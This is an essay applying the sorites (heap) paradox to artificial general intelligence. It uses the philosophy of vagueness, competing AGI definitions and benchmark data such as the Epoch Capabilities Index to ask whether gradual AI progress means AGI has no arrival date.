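# Heap Arguments About AGI: Does Gradual Progress Mean It Has No Arrival Date?

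## The heap paradox and the word "AGI"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. People want a date for it because governments, companies and researchers must decide how soon they need laws, safeguards and employment plans. Forecasters also publish estimates of the year AGI will arrive, and nobody can score those estimates unless its arrival is an event that can be dated.

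According to heap arguments about AGI, there is no moment when AGI arrives. AI systems improve in small steps, so no single release seems to turn a system that is not AGI into one that is. If we start with an early system that plainly was not AGI and work forward release by release, we conclude that AGI never arrives. We can also work backward from a future system that plainly would be AGI, and then we conclude that AGI has already been here for a long time. These conclusions contradict each other, but both come from the same kind of reasoning, which is much older than computers.

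### The puzzle of the heap

Historians usually credit the puzzle to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. Its other name, the sorites, comes from the Greek word for a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), nobody knows why Eubulides introduced it, though the Sceptics later used it as a weapon against the Stoics' claims to knowledge. It has two premises and a conclusion:

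1. A million grains of sand make a heap.
2. Removing one grain never turns a heap into a non-heap.
3. So one grain of sand makes a heap.

We reach the conclusion by applying the second premise 999,999 times. A million grains make a heap, so 999,999 do; since 999,999 do, 999,998 do; and so on down to one. Each step relies only on modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". Rejecting mathematical induction, the principle that carries a property from each number to the next without end, would not block the argument. Dummett (1975) showed in *Wang's Paradox* that, for any particular number of grains, we can instead write out a finite list of conditionals, such as "if a million grains make a heap, then 999,999 do", and reach the same absurdity.

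The argument works equally well in reverse. One grain does not make a heap, and adding a grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains do not make a heap. Together, the two versions seem to prove that every collection of grains is a heap and that none is.

According to the encyclopedia, the argument needs a sorites series, not sand in particular. This is a finite sequence of cases along some dimension that determines whether a word applies. Neighbouring cases differ slightly or not noticeably, and the word is clearly true at one end and clearly false at the other. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, builds one for "tall", as applied to male undergraduates. A student of 200 cm is tall, and if a student of any given height is tall, so is a student 0.1 cm shorter. Repeating this step a thousand times leads to the false conclusion that a student of 100 cm is tall. People reason the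 same way when they put off an unwelcome task on the grounds that one more day won't matter.

### Vague words and the tolerance principle

Philosophers call "heap" and "tall" vague predicates, which are words or phrases with borderline cases and no evident cut-off (the point in a series where the word starts to apply). In a borderline case, a competent, fully informed speaker could reasonably say yes, no or neither. For example, a man who is 1.8 metres tall is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall.

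The words "fully informed" matter in that definition. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, Roy Sorensen describes a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese. She can calculate his body mass index and, if she is still unsure, try a weight-for-height chart. So far the boy is borderline only relative to a method. He is an absolute borderline case if no possible inquiry would settle the question, and we then begin to suspect that the problem is the concept of obesity rather than the measurements. The borderline region usually has blurred edges as well. For example, no evident height separates clearly short men from borderline ones.

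The second premise of the heap argument is an instance of the tolerance principle, the claim that a small enough difference never changes whether a vague predicate applies. *On the Coherence of Vague Predicates* (Wright 1975) introduced the name and defined tolerance for a predicate F and a respect φ in which things vary, where enough change in φ will turn any case of F into a non-case. For "heap", φ is size; for "bald", it is the number of hairs; for "child", it is degree of maturity. F is tolerant with respect to φ if some positive amount of change in φ is too small ever to affect whether F applies.

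The paradox follows from the definition itself. Let δ be a change too small to affect whether F applies, and suppose that a clear case of F and a clear non-case are a distance D apart. About D/δ such changes lead from one to the other, and therefore F must apply at both ends, including the clear non-case. So no word can be tolerant in Wright's sense and also distinguish the two ends of such a series. This leaves the question of why people find the principle believable.

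### Why tolerance looks built in

Wright argues that we apply the word "heap" by rough and ready judgement. If someone tells you to pour out a heap of sand, it would be absurd for your success to depend on a count of the grains. Casual observation is supposed to decide, so if two piles look the same to a casual observer, either both are heaps or neither is. Removing one grain makes no visible difference, so apparently it cannot turn a heap into something else.

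Dummett reached a similar result from a fact about perception. Imagine a clock whose minute hand jumps 6 minutes of arc at the end of every second, and a viewer who cannot detect a movement of less than 24. After one, two and three seconds, the hand looks unmoved to the viewer. After four seconds, it has visibly moved from where it began, even though it looks no different from where it was a second earlier. So A can look the same as B, and B the same as C, while A and C look different.

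A long strip can shade from red to blue so gradually that no two neighbouring patches look different. Any exact boundary for "red" would have to fall between two patches that look alike, so nobody could tell just by looking whether a thing was red. Dummett inferred that words we apply by observation alone must be vague. But "red" seems to follow the rule that whatever looks the same as a red thing is also red, and anyone who applies this rule patch by patch will end up calling blue things red. Dummett concluded that our use of such words is inconsistent, and that we fail to notice only because nobody applies the rule far enough.

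Wright himself raised an obvious reply. Two neighbouring states may fail to agree on where their border runs, but it doesn't follow that a single step towards the other country always leaves you in the one you started from. Perhaps "heap" is similar, and we have never said where the line falls. The absence of a rule requiring a line at a certain point doesn't amount to a rule against drawing one there.

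Wright thought this reply underrates how much we would lose by drawing the line, and "child" is his best example. We expect a rudimentary moral sense of children but not of infants, and we make demands of adults that we would not make of the immature. It would be unfair to base such large differences in what we expect on a difference of one heartbeat in age. And "he has become an adolescent" could not explain a marked change in someone's behaviour if becoming an adolescent might involve no significant change in him. Wright says that when the law forces a sharp line on us, as with the voting age, we accept it but feel that it is artificial.

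Wright, though, argued for tolerance from a picture of language that he wanted to overthrow, so he was not simply endorsing it. In this picture, speaking correctly means following rules, which speakers can discover by reflecting on how they teach a word, what justifies them in applying it and what they use it for. Such reflection leads to the tolerance principle, which yields contradictory instructions. Since people mostly use vague words consistently, Wright concluded that they cannot merely be following the rules that reflection reveals. Later theories of vagueness disagree about what to give up, but most start where Wright and Dummett left off, with a tolerance principle that is hard to disbelieve but cannot be true if taken at face value.

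Dummett's argument carries over to "AGI" only in part. People can't recognize AGI at a glance as they recognize red, and a test can reveal a difference between two systems that no casual user would notice, much as counting reveals a missing grain. His argument applies mainly when people judge an AI system by chatting with it or giving it some work. Wright's point about "child" seems to fit better. People expect the arrival of AGI to explain large changes in the economy and to justify large changes in policy, and a system that barely differs from last month's could hardly do either. This is probably why some people find it silly to say that AGI arrived with a particular minor update.

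### Vague, ambiguous or merely unknown

People can be unsure whether a word applies for reasons that have nothing to do with vagueness. One is plain ignorance. Mahtani imagines a basketball team with an exact minimum height, perhaps 183 cm or perhaps 184 cm, which we have not heard. We cannot sort the students into those who qualify and those who do not, but a boundary exists and a phone call to the coach would give it to us. With "tall" there seems to be nobody to call. (One school of philosophers does hold that vague words have sharp boundaries which we cannot know, a view that most people find hard to credit.)

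Vagueness also differs from ambiguity. An ambiguous word has several distinct meanings, whereas a vague word may have a single meaning with an unclear boundary. Sorensen's example is "child", which can mean either offspring of any age or a young person. A speaker can remove this ambiguity by saying which sense she intended, but she can't remove the remaining vagueness the same way. If she says that by "child" she means anyone under eighteen, her listeners will think she is adopting a special usage for a particular purpose, not reporting where childhood ends.

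Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, used an invented word for numbers to contrast vagueness with ambiguity. Suppose the only rules for "nice" are that numbers above 15 are nice and numbers below 13 are not. The word is then vague, because neither rule settles whether 14 is nice. Fine calls its meaning under-determined. If "nice" instead has two complete rules, "above 15" and "above 14", treated as separate senses, it is ambiguous, and its meaning is over-determined. Each sense gives a definite answer for every number, but 15 is nice only in the second sense.

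The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science classes vagueness as a form of ambiguity because a vague word has many possible precise readings. But the same entry notes that the readings of "tall" differ only slightly ("taller than 185 cm", "taller than 186 cm"), while the two meanings of "bat", the animal and the piece of sports equipment, are unrelated. This is the difference that matters for AGI, whether or not vagueness counts as a form of ambiguity.

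### What people mean by "AGI"

"AGI" resembles "child" in being both ambiguous and vague. Four published definitions show this.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" could mean 51% of the work or 95%, and the share depends on whether we count tasks, hours or wages. "Outperform humans" could mean outperforming a typical employee or the best in the trade, which is much harder. "Highly autonomous" is also vague, because a system may need a person to check its output once a week, once a day or every ten minutes.

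*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Fiedel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a series of grades. Its "Competent AGI" grade requires a system to perform at least as well as the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. This threshold is vague because finding the median requires knowing who counts as a skilled adult, and "a wide range" has no sharper boundary than "heap" does.

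*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper also proposes a battery of tests, which makes the definition far easier to apply. But the idea the tests are meant to capture is still vague, because no exact amount of schooling makes an adult well educated.

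The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs puzzle benchmarks for AI, defines AGI as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills outside its training data. This definition follows the researcher François Chollet in focusing on learning instead of accomplishment. But it is unclear how quickly a system must learn to count as efficient. A person might learn a new card game in ten minutes, while a machine might need an hour or a hundred practice rounds.

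Another source of vagueness affects all four. Piles of sand can at least be ordered by counting their grains. But the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science observes that "intelligent" is vague in more than one dimension, because speakers can differ over which abilities count and how to weigh them, as well as over how much ability is enough. A system that is superb at mathematics and poor at remembering last week's conversation may therefore be a borderline case of AGI, even if everyone agrees on its score on each ability.

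The definitions of AGI also differ from one another, which is a separate problem from their vagueness. Imagine a system that does most paid work better than people do, because its makers trained it at enormous expense on each occupation in turn, but that is hopeless at anything new. It is AGI on OpenAI's definition and clearly not on the ARC Prize Foundation's, and it need not be a borderline case on either. The definitions also differ on physical work. Nursing and plumbing are economically valuable, so they count towards OpenAI's "most", while Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out. Two people using different definitions can end their argument about whether a system is AGI by stating which they mean, but "most" and "a wide range" will be as vague as before. If the system sits untested inside a company, they may also not know what it can do, which is a third problem that testing can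 reduce.

A heap argument must use "AGI" in the same sense throughout. Sorensen gives an example of an argument that fails because a word changes meaning: children ought not to work, and each of us is somebody's child, so nobody ought to work. "AGI" changes meaning in the same way when someone calls a system AGI because it performs well in many jobs, and then credits it with the ability to learn any new job as quickly as a person would.

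## How to set out the argument that AGI has no date

People who build AI systems often say that AGI will not arrive at any particular moment, but they seldom spell out an argument for this. In March 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that AGI is "not going to be an event" and will come through "gradual progress" (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He expected that researchers would have to develop several techniques, for memory, reasoning, planning and learning from video, and then get them to work together, which he thought would take at least a decade. He was rejecting the idea, which he attributed to science fiction, that somebody would discover the secret of AGI, turn on a machine and have it.

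Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes a similar remark from a 2024 interview with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. He said he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time", and that he and his interviewer would probably not agree on the month or even the year of its arrival. In an essay that TechRadar covered, he wrote that the singularity, a supposed era in which technology exceeds human abilities, "happens bit by bit". But in July 2026 Fortune (2026) reported him as saying that we are now in the singularity and that "This is the moment." These remarks may be consistent, since a walker can be sure she is on a hill even if nobody could say where it began.

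### Four claims that sound alike

Remarks like these run together at least four claims:

- No release makes the difference between a system that is not AGI and one that is.
- Nobody will notice when AGI arrives.
- People will not agree on when it arrived.
- The date does not matter.

Only the claim that no release makes the difference can serve as the premise of a heap argument, because it is an instance of the tolerance principle. The other three claims could all be true of an event that happened at an exact time.

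Even if nobody notices AGI arrive, its arrival can still have a date. On the Big Technology Podcast, as Windows Central reported, Altman proposed that people agree that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" without changing the world very much, which implies that it arrived. Suppose that a company defines AGI as a score of 90 on a certain test, leaves a model training overnight and doesn't test it until three months later. The model may have become able to score 90 at 3.14 a.m., while everyone was asleep. AGI would then have arrived at a precise time, though perhaps nobody can now find out when.

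People can also disagree without a vague boundary, because they may be using different definitions. Varanasi's *Here's how far we are from AGI* reports two forecasts from Richard Socher, who runs an AI search company. If AGI means that AI automates 80% of jobs, Socher expects it in three to five years. If it means learning as people do, with human motor, visual, linguistic and logical intelligence, he says it could take 10 to 200 years. Two people who each adopted one of these definitions could argue about the date of AGI for decades, even if both definitions were precise.

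The claim that the date does not matter is a judgement about importance. AI Magazine (2025) printed the view that whether you "declare AGI victory" in 2026 or 2028 matters much less than the smooth exponential curve of progress. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold a related view, that AGI is not a milestone. Someone could accept both views and still think that AGI will arrive on a particular day, just as a historian can believe that a railway opened on a particular day and think it unimportant which day it was.

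LeCun's "gradual progress" comes closest to the claim that no release makes the difference, but it does not imply it. A child grows gradually and still passes 150 cm on a particular day. To get the paradox, we must also assume that the word "AGI" is tolerant, meaning that a small improvement is never enough to make it apply. LeCun did not say this, and he expects human-level AI to arrive eventually, so we should not read him as offering a heap argument.

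### A series of imaginary models

Real AI models are hard to arrange in a sorites series. One release may write better code than its predecessor but worse poetry, which makes it unclear which should come later. LeCun said more generally in the same interview that intelligence is a collection of skills, together with an ability to acquire new ones efficiently, so we cannot rank two systems on a single scale. It is easier to begin with imaginary models designed to avoid this problem.

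Let M0 be a program that can only play chess. Let M100 be a system that at least equals the best humans at every cognitive task, including learning new skills. M1 to M99 come between them. Each model after M0 does every task at least as well as the one before it, and some tasks slightly better. This orders the models without anyone having to decide whether code matters more than poetry.

We can also measure the size of the steps. Suppose there are 10,000 cognitive tasks, and we score each model from 0 to 100 on every task, where 100 means matching or beating the best human. M0 scores 100 for chess and 0 for everything else, so its average is 0.01. M100 averages 100. If progress is even, each model's average is about one point above its predecessor's. If one point seems too large to ignore, we can add 99 models in each gap, so that neighbours differ by about a hundredth of a point.

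M0 plainly isn't AGI in the rough sense we began with, and M100 plainly is. Most people would probably hesitate over M70.

### The forward and backward arguments

The forward argument starts from the chess program:

- F1. M0 is not AGI.
- F2. If M0 is not AGI, then M1 is not AGI.
- F3. If M1 is not AGI, then M2 is not AGI.
- (The same for each later pair.)
- F101. If M99 is not AGI, then M100 is not AGI.
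- F102. So M100 is not AGI.

If we extend the series beyond M100 in equally small steps, we reach the conclusion that AGI never arrives, however capable the systems become.

The backward argument starts from the other end:

- B1. M100 is AGI.
- B2. If M100 is AGI, then M99 is AGI.
- B3. If M99 is AGI, then M98 is AGI.
- (The same for each earlier pair.)
- B101. If M1 is AGI, then M0 is AGI.
- B102. So M0 is AGI.

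People who use this reasoning to show that AGI is already here would stop long before M0, at whichever model resembles today's best systems. But they have no good reason to stop there, because the remaining conditionals are as believable as the ones they have used, and lead to the chess program.

Both arguments depend on the premise that if two neighbouring models differ only slightly, then either both are AGI or neither is. This implies that if M37 is AGI, so is M38, which is harmless because M38 does everything at least as well as M37. But it also implies that if M38 is AGI, so is M37. This causes trouble because it means that an improvement of this size can never turn a model that is not AGI into one that is.

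The backward argument uses the troublesome half directly, in steps such as "if M38 is AGI, then M37 is AGI". The forward argument uses the contrapositives of those steps, such as "if M37 is not AGI, then M38 is not AGI", which are equivalent in standard logic. So the two arguments contain the same hundred conditionals and differ only in where they begin. Someone who finds the forward argument convincing can object only to the backward argument's starting point, by denying that a system equal to the best humans at everything would be AGI.

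Once we grant both starting points, the conclusions contradict each other. The forward argument has M100 failing to be AGI, which B1 denies, and the backward argument has M0 being AGI, which F1 denies. We can hold any two of the three claims involved, but not all three:

| If we accept that | we must conclude that |
|---|---|
| M0 is not AGI, and neighbours never differ | M100 is not AGI |
| M100 is AGI, and neighbours never differ | M0 is AGI |
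| M0 is not AGI, and M100 is AGI | some pair of neighbours differs |

The last row is a third version of the paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the line-drawing sorites. It relies on the fact that any non-empty set of whole numbers from 0 to 100 has a smallest member. Some of the models are AGI, so one of them has the lowest number. Suppose it is M64. Then M63 is not AGI, M64 is, and an improvement of one point on a hundred-point scale made the difference. The philosopher Zach Weber, in *Paradoxes; or, “Here in the Presence of an Absurdity”*, observes that such a cut-off seems both inevitable and incredible. The word has to stop applying somewhere, but whichever exact place we pick, we can't believe it stops there. So it isn't enough to reply that the forward argument's conclusion is absurd, because that reply commits us to a sharp line that many people find just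 as hard to accept.

### Asking a speaker instead

We can also apply the argument to what people say. The encyclopedia describes a "forced march" in which a competent speaker must classify each case in a sorites series in turn. AI companies face something like this, since journalists can ask at every launch whether the new model is AGI. Suppose a spokesperson says that M0 is not AGI. If she never lets a minor update change her answer, she will still say no at M100.

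Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov work out this approach in detail in *Classificatory Sorites, Probabilistic Supervenience, and Rule-Making* (2015). They ask how a person responds to each object, not whether the object is really a heap. In their main example, a woman called Aliya looks at formations of sand and says whether each is a heap, not a heap, both or neither. Even if "heap" is vague, her answer is a definite fact.

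Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov's version requires the same object always to get the same answer. If our spokesperson calls M50 AGI on Monday and denies it on Tuesday, we can't ask her to treat similar models alike, because she doesn't answer consistently about even one model. Since real people do vary in this way, Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov suggest treating the probability of each answer, rather than the answer itself, as fixed by the object. For AGI, this probability might be the share of a large panel of experts who would say that M50 is AGI.

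### The argument for continuous change

A critic might suspect that the paradox comes from dividing progress into releases. A model's abilities also change during training, through a very large number of tiny adjustments, and we might treat this change as smooth.

Weber raises the same issue about Olympus Mons, a Martian volcano 26 km high with slopes so gentle that a person could walk most of the way down. The summit is high up and the foot isn't. To state the ordinary heap argument, Weber has to mark points one centimetre apart along the path, though the slope isn't divided into steps. He therefore gives another version, which he credits to James Chase, for smooth change.

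In the AGI version, each number from 0 to 1 stands for a possible system. The system at 0 has the abilities of M0, the system at 1 has those of M100, and capability rises smoothly in between. There is now no next system, so the tolerance premise becomes the claim that around every system there is some distance, however small, within which the answer to "is it AGI?" stays the same. This distance may vary from system to system.

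This premise implies that the answer is the same everywhere from 0 to 1. The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose that the system at 0 is not AGI and the system at 1 is. Let A contain every number whose system is not AGI, and let B contain all the rest. Since capability only rises, every number in A is below every number in B.
2. Let s be the least upper bound of A, the smallest number that no member of A exceeds. Let t be the greatest lower bound of B, the largest number that no member of B falls below. It is a basic property of the real numbers that both exist.
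3. Then s and t are equal. Since A lies entirely below B, s cannot be greater than t. If s were less than t, there would be numbers between them that belonged to neither set, but we put every number into one or the other.
4. So any stretch around s, however short, contains members of both A and B. The answer therefore changes within every distance of s, which contradicts the premise.

The proof assumes that every system either is AGI or isn't, which doesn't hold under some theories of vagueness. It also assumes that the line has no gaps. If no systems existed between 0.4 and 0.6, AGI could begin at 0.6, and every system would still have the same status as all its close neighbours.

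In *A Topological Sorites* (2010), Weber and Mark Colyvan generalized the argument so that it needs no numerical distances, only a notion of nearness and a connected space, which is roughly one that does not fall into separate pieces. This is useful for AGI because there is no agreed measure of capability. LeCun may be right that skills form a space of many dimensions in which we cannot rank every pair of systems. The argument would still work as long as some unbroken path through that space led from M0 to M100.

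Philosophers disagree about what the result means. Rizza (2013), in *Deconstructing a topological sorites*, suggests that Weber and Colyvan's argument may instead support the claim that such paradoxes cannot arise in a "cohesive" environment. One possible reason is that, in a connected space, a word that never changes within a small enough neighbourhood must apply everywhere or nowhere. A word that applies in only some places is therefore not tolerant of small changes, so the paradox lacks a premise. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov reach a similar conclusion more generally in their earlier paper, *Sorites without vagueness I*. They argue that if responses differ across a suitably connected space, there must be points around which the response changes, however closely we look. They think this dissolves the paradox without any appeal to vague language.

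### A weaker premise that proves nothing

Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov also describe a trap in the wording. The sentence "Any system that is not AGI could improve a little and still not be AGI" is compatible with a sharp boundary, but it sounds like the tolerance premise, and many people would accept it at once.

They make the point with an imaginary conversation. Max consistently sorts the numbers from 0 to 1 into those that are close to 1 and those that are not, so his answer must change at some number v. Eubulides asks a rational person, Alex, to agree that if a number is not close to 1, then a sufficiently small increase leaves it not close to 1. If v itself counts as close, Alex agrees. Eubulides expects to lead her up to 1 by repeated increases, but she points out that "sufficiently small" can depend on the number she has reached. Her steps get smaller as she nears v, and she never reaches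 it.

Suppose that AGI begins at 0.8 on our scale. A system at 0.4 can improve to 0.6, then to 0.7, 0.75 and 0.775, covering half the remaining distance each time without becoming AGI. Every system below 0.8 can improve a little in this way, but a developer who takes steps of 0.05 will soon pass 0.8. The forward argument therefore needs the stronger claim that a step of one fixed size never produces AGI, wherever in the series it is taken. In the continuous version, tolerance has to hold at the boundary point as well as below it. So when someone defends a heap argument by saying that a system can always improve a little without becoming AGI, we should ask whether they mean that the same size of improvement works at every point.

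### The first mammal

Evolution offers a case in which both ends of the series are real. The philosopher David Sanford used mammals to pose a version of the puzzle, and Daniel Dennett later made it better known. It goes roughly like this:

1. Every mammal has a mammal for a mother.
2. Only finitely many mammals have ever lived.
3. If there has been even one mammal, then she had a mammal mother, who had a mammal mother, and so on without end, which would take infinitely many mammals.
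4. So there have never been any mammals.

The reasoning is the backward argument with an unlimited number of steps. If every mammal's mother was a mammal, then a cow's mother, her grandmother and all the mothers before them were mammals too. But the Earth once had no mammals. Wikipedia's *Evolution of mammals* describes a gradual process that began in the middle of the Permian period and took about 70 million years. Many mammal-like species existed by the middle of the Triassic, but true mammals did not evolve until early in the Jurassic. If we assume one generation a year, that is a chain of about 70 million mothers and offspring, and nobody expects it to include a reptile-like mother whose daughter was a mammal.

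The example makes it obvious that heap reasoning is faulty, even before anyone has located the fault. There were once no mammals and now there are, so the argument must go wrong somewhere. The forward argument about AGI is easier to believe because nobody has built M100 yet, so no observation contradicts the conclusion that AGI never arrives.

A line of AI models resembles a line of mothers and daughters in some ways. A company usually builds a new model with much of the code, data and methods it used for the last one. After a minor update, the new model may be so similar to the old one that it would seem odd to call only one of them AGI. Unlike palaeontologists, AI researchers can also run an old model and its successor side by side on the same tasks.

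But biology supports the premise about mothers. An animal inherits its genes from parents of its own kind, which keeps each generation close to the one before. Nothing comparable ties an AI model to its predecessor. A company can change the design or spend ten times as much on training, and a whole line of models may contain only a few dozen releases. So researchers have to measure whether each release is a small step.

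## Are AI models a series of small steps?

Removing a grain of sand from a heap is always the same small change and always leaves fewer grains. A heap argument about AGI requires similar steps between AI models. Each step must be too small to matter, the models must have an order, and the steps must all be of one kind, so that someone who accepts one step has no reason to reject the next. We designed the imaginary models M0 to M100 to meet these conditions, but real models meet them only in part.

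### Measuring the steps

The research institute Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into one score per model. A plain average would be unfair, because most models have taken only some of the tests. Epoch AI instead uses item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who sat different exams. It estimates the capability C of every model and the difficulty D of every benchmark together. In the standard form of the theory, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

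1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is larger for benchmarks that separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. If a is 0.2, for example, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model 5 points more capable scores 73%, and one 25 points less capable scores under 1%.

A point on this index has no natural size, unlike a grain of sand. The scale is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models.

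The table below uses Epoch AI's data as of 1 September 2026 to list GPT-4 and every later model that beat all its predecessors, with the rise from the previous record.

| Model | Released | Score | 90% interval | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 126.19 | 120.8–130.1 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | Feb 2024 | 126.51 | 122.1–128.9 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Apr 2024 | 127.61 | 123.0–128.8 | 1.10 |
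| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.80 | 124.2–130.7 | 1.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 2024 | 130.00 | fixed | 1.20 |
| o1-mini | Sep 2024 | 136.64 | 133.0–138.0 | 6.64 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 142.67 | 140.9–143.7 | 6.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | 144.63 | 142.6–147.3 | 1.96 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 147.06 | 145.3–148.5 | 2.43 |
| o3-pro | Jun 2025 | 147.51 | 146.0–151.3 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 150.00 | fixed | 2.49 |
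| GPT-5 Pro | Oct 2025 | 150.29 | 148.9–152.5 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 153.06 | 151.3–155.1 | 2.77 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec 2025 | 155.07 | 153.0–157.2 | 2.01 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Feb 2026 | 156.22 | 153.7–159.7 | 1.15 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Mar 2026 | 158.55 | 156.1–161.2 | 2.33 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Apr 2026 | 161.71 | 159.0–164.9 | 3.16 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Jun 2026 | 162.48 | 159.3–165.8 | 0.77 |

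The 17 rises have a median of 2.0 points and a mean of 2.1. Two of them, the rises to o1-mini and o1, make up 35% of the total increase. Both were among the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Two more models set records in September 2026. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-6 Astra at 166. These scores come from a later edition of the index, so the last two rises are less certain than the others. Including them hardly changes the median or the mean, but lowers the two big steps' share to 32%.

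A rise of two points is large compared with the steps in Mahtani's heap argument about height, which went from 200 cm down to 100 cm in steps of 0.1 cm. If we scale the climb from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 to the same 100 cm, the median rise is about 5 cm, and the two largest are about 18 cm and 17 cm. A student 0.1 cm shorter than a tall student is surely tall as well, but few people would say this of a student 18 cm shorter.

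A defender of the heap argument can reply that most models never set a record. If we order all the models in Epoch AI's full data set by score, more than a hundred lie between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, and no gap between neighbours is larger than about 2.2 points. For example, DeepSeek-R1 (139.72) and o3-mini (141.49) help to fill the gap between o1-mini and o1. Both came out in January 2025, after o1, but a later model can still count as a step between two earlier ones because whether a system is AGI depends on what it can do. Even so, 2.2 points is about 6 cm on the scale of heights, which is a much larger step than adding a grain of sand to a heap.

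### Neighbours that tests cannot tell apart

The steps look smaller once we allow for measurement error. GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, and Claude 3 Opus's lies inside it, so we can't tell from the available tests which of the two is more capable. If we treat the two fixed scores as exact, the intervals of the old and new record holders overlap in 15 of the 17 steps, all except those to o1-mini and o1.

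The models from o1 to Claude Fable 5 are therefore like the positions of the minute hand in Dummett's example. Each model's interval overlaps with the next one's, but the first and last models are plainly different, since o1's interval ends at 143.7 and Claude Fable 5's begins at 159.3.

Epoch AI counts any increase as a new record, however small, and acknowledges that some of these leads fall within the margin of error. An earlier edition of its data put Claude Fable 5 at 161.00 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.29, so in that edition Claude Fable 5 set no record. Claude Fable 5.1's score also changed, from 164 in Lee's analysis to 166 in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). That revision is as large as the typical step between records. Epoch AI explains that it fits all the scores jointly, so new results for one model can shift the scores of others whose data have not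 changed.

Overlapping intervals are only a rough guide to whether two models differ. For instance, if the same benchmarks inflate both scores, we may know the difference between the models better than we know either score. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents a newer method that compares models directly and gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

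One model can be AGI and another not, even if our tests can't separate them. Suppose we define AGI as a true capability of at least 160 on this index. GPT-5.4 Pro may well fall below that line and GPT-5.5 Pro above it, even though their intervals overlap. As with the minimum height for Mahtani's basketball team, this would be ignorance rather than vagueness, because we would be missing a fact that more tests could supply. To support the tolerance principle, the heap argument needs a reason why the difference wouldn't matter even if we could measure it perfectly.

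### Which of two models is more capable?

Even with perfect measurements, models would be hard to rank because their abilities are uneven. Lee also calculated separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it scored 164 in software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

Which of these two models is more capable depends on how much each subject counts. Suppose, for illustration, that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 in mathematics. If mathematics has weight w and software engineering has weight 1 − w, Astra's lead is 6w − 3(1 − w), or 9w − 3, so Astra is ahead only if mathematics counts for more than a third of the total. Someone who accepts OpenAI's definition of AGI might set the weights by economic value, and there is no reason to expect them to match those of someone who cares mainly about scientific discovery.

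Epoch AI infers the difficulty of each benchmark from the results of models tested on several benchmarks, and it treats performance on harder benchmarks as more informative about general capability. This is less arbitrary than choosing the weights by hand. But a highly specialized model may still get a low score even if it is very capable in its own field, and a benchmark can be statistically informative without testing anything that people mean by AGI.

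Newer models can also be worse than older ones at some tasks. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. By Anthropic's own figures, it scored 51.4% on the AutomationBench test, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, released a day later at a lower price, scored 53.9%. A week after that, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. In *AI #197*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged it intelligent but thought it "took steps back on many forms of usefulness", and he kept using mostly Claude Opus 5.5. This is one user's impression, but many people would rely on that kind of judgement to decide whether a system was AGI.

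Newer versions sometimes score lower on Epoch AI's index. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 121.92, four points less than the March original. GPT-5.1 scored slightly less than GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta scored about three points less than Grok 4.20, which was two months older. The uncertainty intervals overlap in each case, so some of these declines may be noise.

None of them appear in the table of records, because a list of records can only go up. If we list each day that is warmer than every earlier day of the year, the temperatures in the list will also keep rising, even if half the days in spring were colder than the day before. The steady climb in the table is not evidence that each model improves on the last, because we left out the models that didn't set a record.

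### The same models on a different test

The size of a step also depends on the test. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a system in unfamiliar environments that it must explore to work out what to do. Humans can solve all of them. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026, revised in April) gives the best AI score at the March launch as 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

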